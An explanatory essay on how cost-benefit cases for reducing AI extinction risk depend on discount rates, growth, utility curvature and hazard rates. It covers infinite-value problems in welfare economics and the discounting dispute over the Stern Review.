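# How expected-value cases for reducing AI risk depend on growth, discount and catastrophe rates

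## What goes into an expected-value case for reducing AI risk

An expected-value case for reducing AI risk is an argument that AI safety work is worth funding because a small cut in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, exceeds the money spent. The catastrophe is usually human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, after the arrival of AI systems that outperform people at most tasks. Engineers do the same kind of calculation when they assess a flood barrier, but a flood does limited damage. Extinction would eliminate all future years of human life, so the result depends on how much those years are worth today.

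Written out, the sum is:

> benefit = cut in the probability of catastrophe × present value of the future

Present value is what a stream of future benefits is worth now. Calculating it involves discounting, which gives later benefits whatever smaller weight they deserve. An action passes a cost-benefit test when its benefit exceeds its cost. A charity with a fixed budget faces a harder test, because the benefit must also exceed what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

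The calculation uses the absolute cut in probability, so a programme that removes a hundredth of a 5% risk counts as a cut of 0.05 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list guesses at the starting risk from near zero (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky). They also report that in March 2026 the mean forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three of the five points coming from AI. There is much less evidence on how far a given amount of money lowers the risk, and the published cases mostly assume a figure.

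### Published estimates

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future matter most when a society decides how to spend its money. They start by estimating how many people are still to come. A civilisation that stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives a century, will contain 10^14 lives, while one that fills the Milky Way with digital minds could contain 10^45. These scenarios differ by so many orders of magnitude that the largest one a person takes at all seriously mostly determines the average. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy contributes 10^32 expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate, 10^18 as a low one and 10^14 as a "restricted" one, which excludes space settlement and digital minds.

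For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse over the coming century. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would reduce that risk by 1%, an absolute reduction of one in 100,000. The 0.1% is cautious compared with the 1–10% they consider typical of expert judgement. The 1% is their own estimate, and they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide it. They compare this spending with distributing insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table compares their AI figures with those for two other risks, with each reduction scaled to $1 billion.

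| Spending | Cut in risk per $1 billion | Lives per $100 if 10^14 are to come | Lives per $100 if 10^24 are to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 trillion |
| Past tracking of large asteroids | 5 in a billion | 0.05 | 500 million |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | about 2 in a billion | 0.02 | 200 million |
| Bednets | none | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With 10^24 lives to come, every other option in the table does far more good than bednets. With 10^14, asteroid tracking is only twice as good as bednets and pandemic spending is slightly worse, while AI safety is still 4,000 times better. That lead comes from the one-in-100,000 cut in risk, the least documented number in the table. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that bednets would do more good than AI safety if there were 10^14 future people, the risk from AI were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of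 that risk. In that case, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives. They think this combination of assumptions is unreasonable, but grant that the point is contentious.

They also assume that an option is worth its expected value, that the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, and that future lives are good on average. They think the argument survives without most of their assumptions about value, but they call a zero rate of pure time preference "near-essential". Pure time preference is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. A short calculation supports their view. The restricted estimate amounts to 100 million lives a year for a million years, or 10^14 lives. If the lives of each year count 1% less than those of the year before, the total falls to about 10^10. The $100 then saves 0.01 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on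 bednets.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used even larger numbers. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) takes 10^52 lives of ordinary length as the potential of a technologically mature civilisation that runs emulated human minds. Bostrom gave that figure a 1% chance of being correct and calculated the value of cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The result is 10^30 lives, which Bostrom described as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, points out that the multiple should be 10^21, so the published figure was ten billion times too small, an error that is easy to miss when all the numbers are so large.

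Grilo's own calculation multiplies the reduction in existential risk per dollar by the expected number of future lives. For the first number, Grilo collected the minimum standards of cost-effectiveness that funders and researchers have suggested for spending on existential risk, and took their median, a reduction of 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar. For the second, Grilo assumes that the number of future lives is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10^23 and 10^54, which gives a mean of 1.40 × 10^52. The product is 3.04 × 10^39 lives per dollar. Almost all of that comes from the top of the range, because the mean is approximately the upper limit divided by 71. Lowering the upper limit from 10^54 to 10^44 would reduce the result by a factor of nearly seven billion.

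Grilo sets up the sum in order to reject it. The sum assumes that probability removed from early human extinction spreads over all other futures in proportion to how likely they already were, including the astronomically large ones. Grilo expects nearly all of it to go to futures only slightly better than early extinction. Similarly, a pen that vanished from a desk ten minutes ago could be 180 million kilometres away if it had travelled at the speed of light, but people would start looking for it near the desk.

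Two replies under the essay dispute this. Owen Cotton-Barratt answers that averting a death raises life expectancy a good deal, however short the period of danger, unless the person would have died moments later anyway. Another commenter, Fin, imagines a healthy 22-year-old on a desert island who must make one dangerous week-long crossing by raft and can expect a normal lifespan if they survive it. The dispute is about whether humanity's situation is like that crossing or like a life of unending danger. Grilo is right that the usual calculation needs an argument on this point and seldom includes one. But the essay's numerical example has the added probability decay exponentially with the number of future lives, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. It would be better to put a yearly rate on the later dangers and calculate how it changes the total.

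### How much a later year counts

Counting lives gives every year's people the same weight and leaves their living standards out. Economic models start from consumption, the goods and services that a person uses in a year, and convert it into welfare. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a standard formula, given here with θ where Jones writes γ:

> u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ)

When θ equals 1, the second term becomes log c. θ is the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. One more unit of consumption adds c^(−θ) to welfare, so doubling consumption halves the value of the next dollar when θ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when θ is 2.

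The constant ū is needed because Jones sets the welfare of the dead at zero, so a life worth living must have a positive score, and the second term is negative when θ is above 1. Jones chooses ū using the value of a statistical life, the money people will pay to avert one expected death, which is around $10 million in the United States. For a 40-year-old with 40 years to go, that makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1, ū must then be 6 for θ = 1 and 7 for θ = 2. When θ = 2, welfare is 6 today and can never pass 7, however rich people become. Economists call this bounded utility, and it holds whenever θ is above 1. Growiec and Prettner use the same formula with a different constant, 1/(θ − 1), and measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence.

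The remaining quantities are yearly rates.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | pure time preference | how much less welfare counts for each year that it comes later, for that reason alone |
| g | growth rate | growth of consumption per person |
| n | population growth rate | growth of the number of people |
| m | background hazard rate | chance that civilisation ends from causes the action does not affect |
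| r | consumption discount rate | how much less a unit of future goods is worth than a unit today |

The last of these follows from the others by the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked on the problem of optimal saving in 1928. Compare one unit of goods today with one unit in t years' time. Today's unit adds c₀^(−θ) to welfare, where c₀ is present consumption. By year t consumption has grown to c₀e^(gt), so the later unit adds only c₀^(−θ) × e^(−θgt). That welfare also shrinks by a factor e^(−ρt) for coming later, and by e^(−mt) for the chance that nobody is left to enjoy it. Dividing the later unit's worth by today's leaves e^(−(ρ + θg + m)t), and therefore:

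> r = ρ + θg + m

The constant ū drops out because it adds the same amount to welfare at every level of consumption. Population growth also drops out, because when twice as many people share a unit of goods, each gets half as much and the total gain in welfare is the same.

Governments use this rule for roads and hospitals. The UK government's 2026 *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* breaks down the official British rate of 3.5% into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (multiplied by a curvature of 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk. At that rate, £1 of benefit in 30 years' time counts as about 36p. The 1% is only a loose stand-in for m. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* says it covers such things as natural disasters unconnected with the project, and a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and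 fall with national income.

### From yearly rates to a total

The consumption discount rate is the right tool for an extra pound or dollar. A whole year of human existence is a different object, because its worth is the number of people alive multiplied by the welfare of each. Suppose welfare per person grows at a rate w. A year that lies t years ahead then counts e^(−(ρ + m − n − w)t) times as much as the present one. The exponent contains the net discount rate:

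> net discount rate = ρ + m − n − w

If the net discount rate d is constant and above zero, the area under the curve e^(−dt) from now to the end of time is 1/d. Adding up all future years therefore makes the future worth 1/d times the present year, a multiple called V in the rest of the text.

If there is no pure time preference and population and welfare are constant, V depends only on the hazard rate m and equals 1/m. This is the number of years humanity can expect to last, as Growiec and Prettner also find. Jones leaves out any continuing hazard and holds population constant, so the endless future is worth 1/ρ years. If population grows at rate n, this becomes 1/(ρ − n).

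Welfare grows more slowly than consumption, so the growth rate of consumption, g, cannot be used in place of w. With θ = 1 and Jones's starting welfare of 6, 2% growth in consumption adds 0.02 to welfare in the first year, a gain of a third of one per cent, and the percentage falls as welfare rises. For the same reason, r and the net discount rate can differ widely. On the British values, if the whole catastrophe term is used for m and population is steady, r is 3.5%, while the net rate starts near 1.2% and rises slowly towards 1.5%. The future is then worth about 81 present years.

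Dividing 1 by 3.5% gives only 29 because it holds the money value of a year of life at today's level forever. If that value rises as people become richer and can pay more for safety, discounting at 3.5% gives 81 again.

### A worked example

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a $1 billion programme lowers the probability of human extinction by one in ten million. That reduction is a hundredth of what Greaves and MacAskill assume for the same money, and about one two-thousandth of the standard in Grilo's calculation. A year of humanity at today's level is valued at $100 trillion, close to the world's yearly output. This is a low figure. Applying Jones's $250,000 per year of life to eight billion people would give $2,000 trillion, although most people are much poorer than Americans and could not pay nearly as much for their safety.

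One ten-millionth of $100 trillion is $10 million. If the future is worth V present years, the programme's benefit is therefore $10 million × V, and its benefit-cost ratio is 0.01 × V.

| Net discount rate | V, in present years | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |

The programme, its price and its effect on the risk are the same in all three rows, but it returns a fifth of its cost in the first row and ten times its cost in the last. Economists disagree over a range about this wide. Growiec and Prettner run their models with ρ, net of population growth, from 0.2% to 5%. With steady welfare and no other hazard, the benefit-cost ratio is 5 at 0.2% and 0.2 at 5%.

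Equal reductions in the rate also raise V by very different amounts. Lowering a rate of 5% by a tenth of a percentage point adds less than half a year to V. The same reduction adds 500 years at 0.2%, and at 0.1% it brings the rate to zero, where the sum is no longer finite.

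## Why the total becomes infinite when growth catches up with the discount rate

A stream of benefits that grows as fast as the discount rate has no finite present value. Suppose a benefit is worth B this year and grows at a rate g for ever, while the discount rate is r. The benefit t years from now is Be^(gt), and discounting multiplies it by e^(−rt), which leaves Be^(−(r−g)t). The first T years together are worth:

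> B × (1 − e^(−(r−g)T)) / (r − g)

When r is larger than g, the exponential term shrinks towards zero as T increases, and the total approaches B/(r − g). When r equals g, growth cancels discounting. Every year then adds the same B, and the total after T years is B × T, which grows without limit. When g is larger than r, each year adds more than the one before.

Finance courses teach the same formula for payments that grow for ever. The textbook chapter *Growth Perpetuities* values a payment of $105 next year, growing by 5% a year and discounted at 10%, at $105/(0.10 − 0.05), or $2,100. With 9% growth from the same base of $100, the value would be $109/0.01, or $10,900. The formula works only while the growth rate g is below the discount rate r. When g is larger, a spreadsheet will still return a number, but it is meaningless. For example, with r at 3% and g at 4%, an ever-growing benefit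 comes out at minus 100 times its present size.

The total, V, is inversely proportional to the gap between the two rates, so narrowing the gap by a tenth of a percentage point raises V by only 2% when the gap is 5% but doubles it when the gap is 0.2%. An analyst who knew the gap to the nearest tenth of a percentage point would therefore know V quite well if the gap were near 5%, but only to within a factor of two if it were near 0.2%.

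A narrow gap between the discount rate r and the growth rate g also puts much of the total value far in the future. The share still to come after T years is e^(−(r−g)T). With a gap of 5 percentage points, half of the total arrives in the first 14 years. With a gap of 0.1 points, half arrives after year 693, so the total depends mostly on guesses about economies many centuries from now.

### When the total is finite

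Whether growth can catch up with discounting depends on the kind of loss a catastrophe causes. Suppose climate damage makes everyone 1% poorer in every future year. The loss, measured in goods, grows at g + n because people become richer and more numerous. Its present value is the first year's loss divided by r − g − n. Under the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + θg + m, this denominator equals ρ + m − n − (1 − θ)g, so the total is finite if ρ + m − n is larger than (1 − θ)g.

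Extinction removes all of each year's welfare, including the constant ū. When θ is below 1, the part of welfare that comes from consumption grows without limit at rate (1 − θ)g and eventually far exceeds the constant. The total therefore becomes infinite under the same condition as for the loss of a fixed share of consumption.

With θ equal to 1, steady growth adds the same amount to welfare every year, whatever its level. Something that rises by equal steps cannot keep pace with a discount factor that shrinks by an equal percentage, so the total is finite as long as ρ + m − n is above zero. If d stands for ρ + m − n, and u₀ for welfare per person today:

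> V = 1/d + g/(u₀ × d²)

With Jones's starting welfare of 6 and a d of 1%, V is 133 at 2% growth and 267 at 10% growth. Growth matters even less when θ is above 1, because welfare then has a ceiling. At θ = 2, V is 111 at 2% growth and stays below 117 at any growth rate.

| What is lost | Curvature θ | The total is finite if |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of consumption | any value | ρ + m − n > (1 − θ)g |
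| Everything (extinction) | below 1 | ρ + m − n > (1 − θ)g |
| Everything (extinction) | 1 or above | ρ + m − n > 0 |

The same assumptions can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose population growth offsets pure time preference and background hazards (ρ + m − n = 0), θ is 2, and consumption per person grows 2% a year. A permanent 1% loss of consumption then has a present value of 50 times the first year's loss. The loss from extinction is infinite, because every future year counts for about as much as this one. An economist could therefore use these numbers throughout a study of climate damage without noticing the problem.

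### Why growth and the discount rate move together

An analyst might hold r at 3%, raise g from 2% to 3%, and conclude that one extra point of growth turns a future worth 100 years into an infinite one. That is a fair experiment for a single company, which can grow faster without making everyone richer. It is a mistake when the stream is the consumption of all humanity, because r contains θg. Richer descendants gain less from each extra unit of goods, so r rises by θ points for every point added to g. With a steady population:

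> r − g = ρ + m + (θ − 1)g

An extra percentage point of growth widens the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate by one point when θ is 2, and narrows it by 0.3 points when θ is 0.7. When θ is 1, growth has no effect on the gap, which stays at ρ + m (0.1% in the Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change). When ρ + m is positive and population is steady, growth can catch up with the discount rate only if θ is below 1.

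The next table shows this for a θ of 0.7, the lowest value in Growiec and Prettner, with ρ + m at 1% and a steady population. The constant ū is zero, so welfare grows at 0.3 × g from the start. The last column gives the benefit-cost ratio of the $1 billion programme, which is 0.01 × V.

| Growth g | Discount rate r | Gap r − g | V, in present years | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 143 | 1.4 |
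| 2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 250 | 2.5 |
| 3% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3.3% | 3.31% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3.33% or more | 3.33% or more | zero or less | infinite | infinite |

Raising growth from 1% to 2% adds 107 years to V, and raising it from 2% to 3% adds 750. Another 0.3 percentage points is enough to multiply V by ten. Nobody can forecast growth that precisely for the next decade, let alone for the thousands of years over which the value in the fourth row accrues. Growth of 3.33% would also make people about 28 times richer every century forever, which physical limits may well rule out.

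A different value of the constant ū changes the finite totals but not the growth rate at which the total becomes infinite. If ū is 2.67, so that a year of life is again worth six times consumption, V falls to 124, 183 and 600 at growth rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, and it still becomes infinite at 3.33%.

Growiec and Prettner use values of ρ, net of population growth, from 0.2% to 5%. With θ at 0.7 and no other hazard, the total becomes infinite once growth reaches 0.67% at the low end of that range, or 16.7% at the high end. Growiec and Prettner associate a technological singularity with growth at least ten times faster than before, which means at least 20% from a base of 2%. Models of AI and growth can therefore produce infinite totals even at discount rates that most economists would call high.

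### What an infinite total means for a decision

In the bottom row of the table, the $1 billion programme returns infinitely more than it costs, as does every other action that makes extinction less likely. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would have the same infinite benefit as one that removed a trillionth of it, and either would still return infinitely more than it cost if its price were a thousand times higher.

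The benefit of a programme is the expected value of the future with it minus the expected value of the future without it. If humanity has some chance of surviving in either case, both values are infinite, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. An infinite benefit-cost ratio is therefore a sign that the method has stopped working, not an extremely strong argument for AI safety.

Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) compares a future with a welfare of 1 in every period to one with a welfare of 2. The second is better in every period, but both totals are infinite, so comparing totals ranks them as equal. The same problem arises in economic proofs. Acemoglu's *Economic Growth* (2016) proves that no reallocation of goods can improve on a competitive market for some people without hurting others. The last step of the proof compares two sums, and if these were infinite, the conclusion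 would read "∞ < ∞".

Infinite totals are a particular problem for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, because its case depends on the future being vast. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that if the future contains infinite value, many of the theories that support longtermism seem to imply that no available action is better than any other.

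### Ways to compare infinite futures

One response is to stop counting at some date, which makes the total finite. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of future lives, for example, uses a limit of a million years. But the answer then depends heavily on the date chosen. At exactly 3.33% growth, the $1 billion programme has a benefit-cost ratio of 10 if the count stops after 1,000 years, 100 after 10,000 years and 10,000 after a million. At 4% growth, the ratio is 32 after 1,000 years and about 2.4 billion after 10,000.

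The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains why economists seldom end the planning horizon at a fixed date. A planner who stops at year T does not know that the world will end then, so the planner has to decide how much to leave for later years. That requires valuing the years after T, which the horizon was supposed to exclude.

The total can be infinite even if humanity is certain to die out at some point. Growiec and Prettner give the example of a civilisation whose chance of surviving to year t is 1/t. It is certain to end, but its expected lifespan is infinite. Ord adds that the expected lifespan can also be infinite under a constant yearly hazard if nobody knows how low that hazard is.

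In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey refused to discount later enjoyment, so he looked for another way to obtain a finite sum. He assumed that enjoyment has a maximum, which he called bliss, and added up how far each year falls short of it. The best plan has the smallest total shortfall. He derived the rule that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the distance from bliss. In his illustration, bliss is 8 units of enjoyment, and a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it. Spending the other £200 yields 3 units, which is 5 short of bliss. An extra pound at that level is worth about a sixtieth of a unit, so £300 multiplied by 1/60 gives the required 5.

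The method needs a ceiling on enjoyment, so in the standard formula it works only when θ is above 1. Enjoyment must also approach that ceiling fast enough. With θ = 2, the shortfall in a year with consumption c is 1/c. If consumption starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year, the shortfalls add up to 50 units. If consumption rises by a fixed amount each year, the shortfalls shrink too slowly and their sum is infinite again. According to HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions*, the economist Sukhamoy Chakravarty made the general point in 1962.

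A more basic difficulty for AI risk is that Ramsey's method can compare ways of growing rich for a civilisation that is certain to survive, but not two different risks of extinction. Ramsey assumed that no misfortune would sweep away the community's savings. If extinction brings zero welfare for ever, every later year falls short by the whole of bliss, so the total shortfall is infinite. A 1% chance of extinction and a 10% chance then have the same infinite expected shortfall.

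*Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon* (von Weizsäcker, 1965) introduced the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals and so avoids infinite sums. One future is better than another if its running total stays ahead after some date. For example, a steady welfare of 2 beats a steady welfare of 1 from the first period onwards. The criterion does not require an upper limit on welfare.

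Comparing running totals cannot rank every pair of futures, however. The HET Website compares the stream 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0 and so on with 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4 and so on. The first has the larger running total after every odd period and the second after every even one, so neither overtakes the other for good. There may also be no best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an economy that consists of a single cake, which every generation must eat from and nobody can add to. Sharing more evenly improves any unequal division, but an equal division among infinitely many generations gives each of them nothing, which is the worst plan.

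The overtaking criterion also doesn't measure how much better one option is than another, which a cost-benefit test requires. At 3.33% growth, a $1 billion programme that cuts risk by one in ten million overtakes doing nothing after 100 years. Giving up an entire year's output, $100 trillion, for the same cut in risk would overtake doing nothing after ten million years. The criterion ranks both above inaction, and would do so for any finite price and any cut in risk, however small.

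A reader's comment under Ord's *Robust longterm comparisons* suggests comparing two futures by the ratio of their running totals, or the difference between them, as the time horizon grows. The ratio of the steady 2 to the steady 1 is 2 at every date, so it measures how much better the first is even though both totals are infinite. Ord is sympathetic but warns that the result can depend on what the analyst adds up. For example, the same people might eventually live in both futures, and live equally well, but one future might have only half the population at any moment. Adding up welfare by date makes that future half as good, while adding it up person by person makes the two equal. This ambiguity does not arise when the totals are finite.

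Ratios have another weakness when one side of the comparison is a fixed sum of money. A one-off cost of $1 billion becomes a smaller and smaller share of a running total that grows without limit, so its effect on the ratio shrinks towards zero. The difference between the totals grows without limit for any cut in the risk, so neither measure can show whether $1 billion is too much to pay.

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord proposes using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinities of many different sizes. If ω is the sum of 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, then 2 + 2 + 2 and so on is 2ω, and a future that loses one unit in its first period is worth ω − 1. At 3.33% growth, the benefit of the $1 billion programme becomes ω/10,000,000 present years, and a programme that cuts the risk twice as much is worth exactly twice that. This improves on the overtaking criterion, which ranks options but doesn't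 measure how much better one is than another. But ω/10,000,000 is still infinite, so it exceeds the value of any finite number of bednets, and the comparison between reducing extinction risk and saving lives today is as lopsided as before.

The numbers can also be ambiguous. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on is either about half of ω or about minus half of ω, depending on the choice of an "ultrafilter", a rule about which infinite sets of positions count as large. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) mentions this as a new problem that the solution creates, since nothing determines which ultrafilter is right. Ord prefers to accept only comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter, which leaves some pairs of futures unranked. The resulting ranking is identical to the one the overtaking criterion gives.

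### Equal treatment of generations

Each of these repairs leaves something out because treating all generations equally conflicts with other reasonable requirements on a ranking of infinite futures. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed this in 1960, and Peter Diamond developed the point in 1965. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such requirements for a function that assigns a value to every possible future. The function should be monotonic, meaning that a future gets a higher value if some generation is better off and none is worse off. It should also be continuous, meaning that nearly identical futures get nearly identical values. Any function that meets both requirements must give some generations more weight than others.

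The conflict is easiest to see if two futures count as hardly different when they match for a very long time. Suppose every generation has the same welfare in one future, the plain one, and the other futures differ from it only in that a single generation gets the same small amount of extra welfare. Equal treatment requires all these other futures to have the same value, whichever generation gets the extra. But the later that generation comes, the longer its future matches the plain one, so by continuity its value must come arbitrarily close to the plain value. Since the other futures all have the same value, that value must equal the plain one, which contradicts monotonicity's requirement that it be higher.

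The difficulty remains even if we give up continuity. Ord cites later results by William Zame, Luc Lauwers and Ram Sewak Dubey on rankings that keep monotonicity and treat generations equally, in the limited sense that swapping finitely many of them changes nothing. Every such ranking either leaves some pairs of futures unranked or depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. In the second case a complete ranking exists, but nobody can write it down and use it.

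Many economists avoid the infinite total by adopting a positive rate of pure time preference, which makes the total finite whenever welfare per person is bounded and population is steady. Ord objects that this also changes the answer in ordinary finite cases. For example, a planner who discounts welfare at 1% a year counts a death in 70 years as half as bad as a death today.

The theorem also does little to narrow down what the rate should be. It rules out equal weights, but any positive rate satisfies it, so with steady welfare and no other hazard V could be 20 (at 5%) or a million (at 0.0001%). It also applies only to futures that are certain to last for ever. If civilisation faces a constant yearly hazard, the expected total can be finite even with no pure time preference, because each generation is weighted only by its probability of existing, which falls over time.

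## What the climate debate showed about low discount rates

Economists have argued at length about a case for action that depended on a gap of a tenth of a percentage point between the discount rate and the growth rate. In the Stern Review (2006), the economist Nicholas Stern estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5%, and possibly 20%, of world consumption every year, forever. Holding greenhouse gases to a moderate level would cost about 1% of world output a year. Most economists who had modelled climate policy, especially William Nordhaus of Yale, recommended small cuts in emissions at first and larger ones later. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, argues that Stern reached a different answer mainly because he chose a very low discount rate.

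### Stern's parameters and the distant future

Stern discounts welfare by 0.1% a year, solely to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, so ρ + m is 0.1% with pure time preference at zero. He sets θ at 1 and growth per person at about 1.3%, which makes r about 1.4%, or 0.1 percentage points above g. Weitzman complains that fixing this gap regardless of growth amounts to "stacking the deck".

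The table compares Stern's values with three other sets. William Cline's come from a 1992 study that also called for large cuts in emissions. The "usual view" is Weitzman's guess at what most economists would accept. Nordhaus's ρ and θ are the values Dietz and Stern (2008) attribute to him in *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change*, and his growth rate is the one that, combined with them, gives a long-run discount rate of 4.5%.

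| Parameters | ρ + m | θ | g | r | Gap r − g | Worth today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% | $247 |
| Cline | 0% | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% | $223 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3% | $11 |
| Usual view | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 4% | $2.50 |

Weitzman reduces the dispute to whether to give up 1% of output now to prevent a loss of 5% of output a century from now. With growth rate g and discount rate r, the benefit-cost ratio is 5 × e^(100(g − r)), which is 4.5 on Stern's values and about 0.1 on the usual ones.

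A gap of 0.1% also puts most of the damage very far in the future. If damage as a share of consumption rises linearly from zero in 2006 until 2200 and then stays constant for ever, then on Stern's parameters only 9% of its present value falls before 2200, and half falls after about 2795. Nordhaus similarly found in 2007 that more than half of the damage in the Review's own estimate came after 2800. On Nordhaus's parameters, 98% of the present value in this example falls before 2200, and half falls before 2062. Stern's team simulated the climate and the economy only to 2200, so most of their total came from extrapolation.

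### Nordhaus's wrinkle

In the same 2007 review, Nordhaus turned this into a thought experiment in which scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will lower consumption by 0.1% forever, starting in 2200. A single payment today would remove it. On Stern's parameters, the largest payment worth making can be calculated in four steps.

1. With θ at 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption. Losing 0.1% of consumption therefore costs 0.001 units of welfare in any year, however rich people have become.
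2. If the loss began today, discounting at 0.1% would make the endless series worth 1,000 times the first year's loss, or 1 unit.
3. The loss begins after about 194 years, which multiplies the total by e^(−0.194) and leaves 0.82 units.
4. Giving up a share x of this year's consumption costs −log(1 − x) units. That equals 0.82 when x is 56%.

Nordhaus also calculated 56% of a year's world consumption, or about $30 trillion at the time. For an average person, he wrote, this meant consumption falling from $10,000 to $4,400 for a year so that people two centuries later could have $130,000 instead of $129,870.

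The result disappears when the gap widens, and it hardly matters which parameter widens it. With growth at 1.3%, raising only θ, from 1 to 2, cuts the payment to 0.5% of a year's consumption. Raising only ρ + m, to 1.5%, cuts it to 0.4%. Raising both cuts it to 0.02%.

The experiment applies the formula correctly, but its premise is odd. Nobody could know that a loss would stay at 0.1% for thousands of years, and a person who did know it might reasonably consider a thousand years of small losses a large loss. It is more troubling that people with $10,000 make a large sacrifice for people with $130,000. That result comes as much from a low θ as from counting all generations equally, and some economists who shared Stern's view of future generations objected to his results for that reason.

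### Dasgupta's saving rate

Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, has little quarrel with the 0.1% but calls a θ of 1 "deeply unsatisfactory", because it shows so little concern about inequality between rich and poor generations. His test is to ask how much people with these values should save. Take an economy in which investment earns 4% a year and saving is the only source of growth. If people save a share s of their income, consumption grows at s × 4%, and the Ramsey rule becomes:

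> 4% = 0.1% + 1 × s × 4%

The solution is a saving rate of s = 97.5%, when Britain was saving about 15%. Weitzman uses the same argument and finds an implied saving rate of about 100%, whatever the return on investment.

However, the model is too crude to be evidence against Stern's numbers in particular. With the usual view's numbers (a ρ of 2%, a θ of 2 and a 6% return), it implies that people should save 33%, which is still more than double the British rate. With Stern's ρ of 0.1% and a 4% return, θ would have to be 6.5 to bring saving down to 15%, and hardly any economist defends that value.

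Dietz and Stern reply that the result depends on leaving out technical progress. If new technology drives much of growth, people get richer without saving nearly everything, and a θ of 1 with a very low ρ is consistent with present saving rates. The textbook growth model partly supports them, because its best saving rate never exceeds capital's share of national income, about a third.

But if people saved at that rate, capital would become so plentiful that its return would fall to Stern's 1.4%, which is less than investors earn now. At 4%, a dollar invested today becomes $55 in a century, while a climate project needs to return only $4 per dollar over the same period to pass a test at 1.4%. Nordhaus and others argued on these grounds for investing in machinery and education first and spending more on the climate later, when people would be richer.

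Dietz and Stern also concede some ground on θ. They test it with transfers from a rich person to someone with a fifth of the income. At θ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 25 times as much to the poorer person, so the transfer is an improvement even if 96 cents of each dollar are lost along the way. They doubt that many societies behave as if they believed that. At θ = 1, the tolerable loss is 80 cents. They accept a range from 1 to 2 for testing results, think 1 to 1.5 will interest most people, and recognise a plausible ethical case for going above 1. With Stern's other values, raising θ from 1 to 1.5 widens the gap between the discount rate and growth from 0.1% to 0.75%, which cuts the present value of a permanent loss from 1,000 times the first year's loss to 133 times.

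### How much of the result came from discounting

Nordhaus gave Dasgupta figures that separate the effect of the discount rate from that of the climate science. They are estimates of the social price of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton. Nordhaus's model, with θ at 1 and a ρ that starts at 3% and falls to about 1% over three centuries, gave $13 per ton of carbon. With Stern's ρ of 0.1%, the same model gave $150. Stern's central estimate was about $310. The discount rate alone therefore accounts for a factor of more than eleven, and the other differences between the two estimates for a factor of about two.

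Dasgupta concludes that Stern's case rests more on views about fairness between generations than on new facts about the climate. Yet he also reports that a slightly more alarming worst case raised the figure from $150 to $400. When the discount rate is low, the result is very sensitive to the worst outcomes. Dietz and Stern make the same point by running Stern's model in four ways. Each result is the total cost of unchecked warming, as a permanent percentage loss of consumption per person.

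| Parameters | Best guess for each input | Full range of outcomes, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|
| ρ + m = 0.1%, θ = 1 | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| ρ + m = 1.5%, θ = 2 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

They say that neither ethics nor risk alone closes the gap, and the table supports this. But changing the ethical parameters has a larger effect than ignoring risk. It divides the cost by 6 in the first column and by 10 in the second, while ignoring risk divides it by 3 in the first row and by less than 2 in the second.

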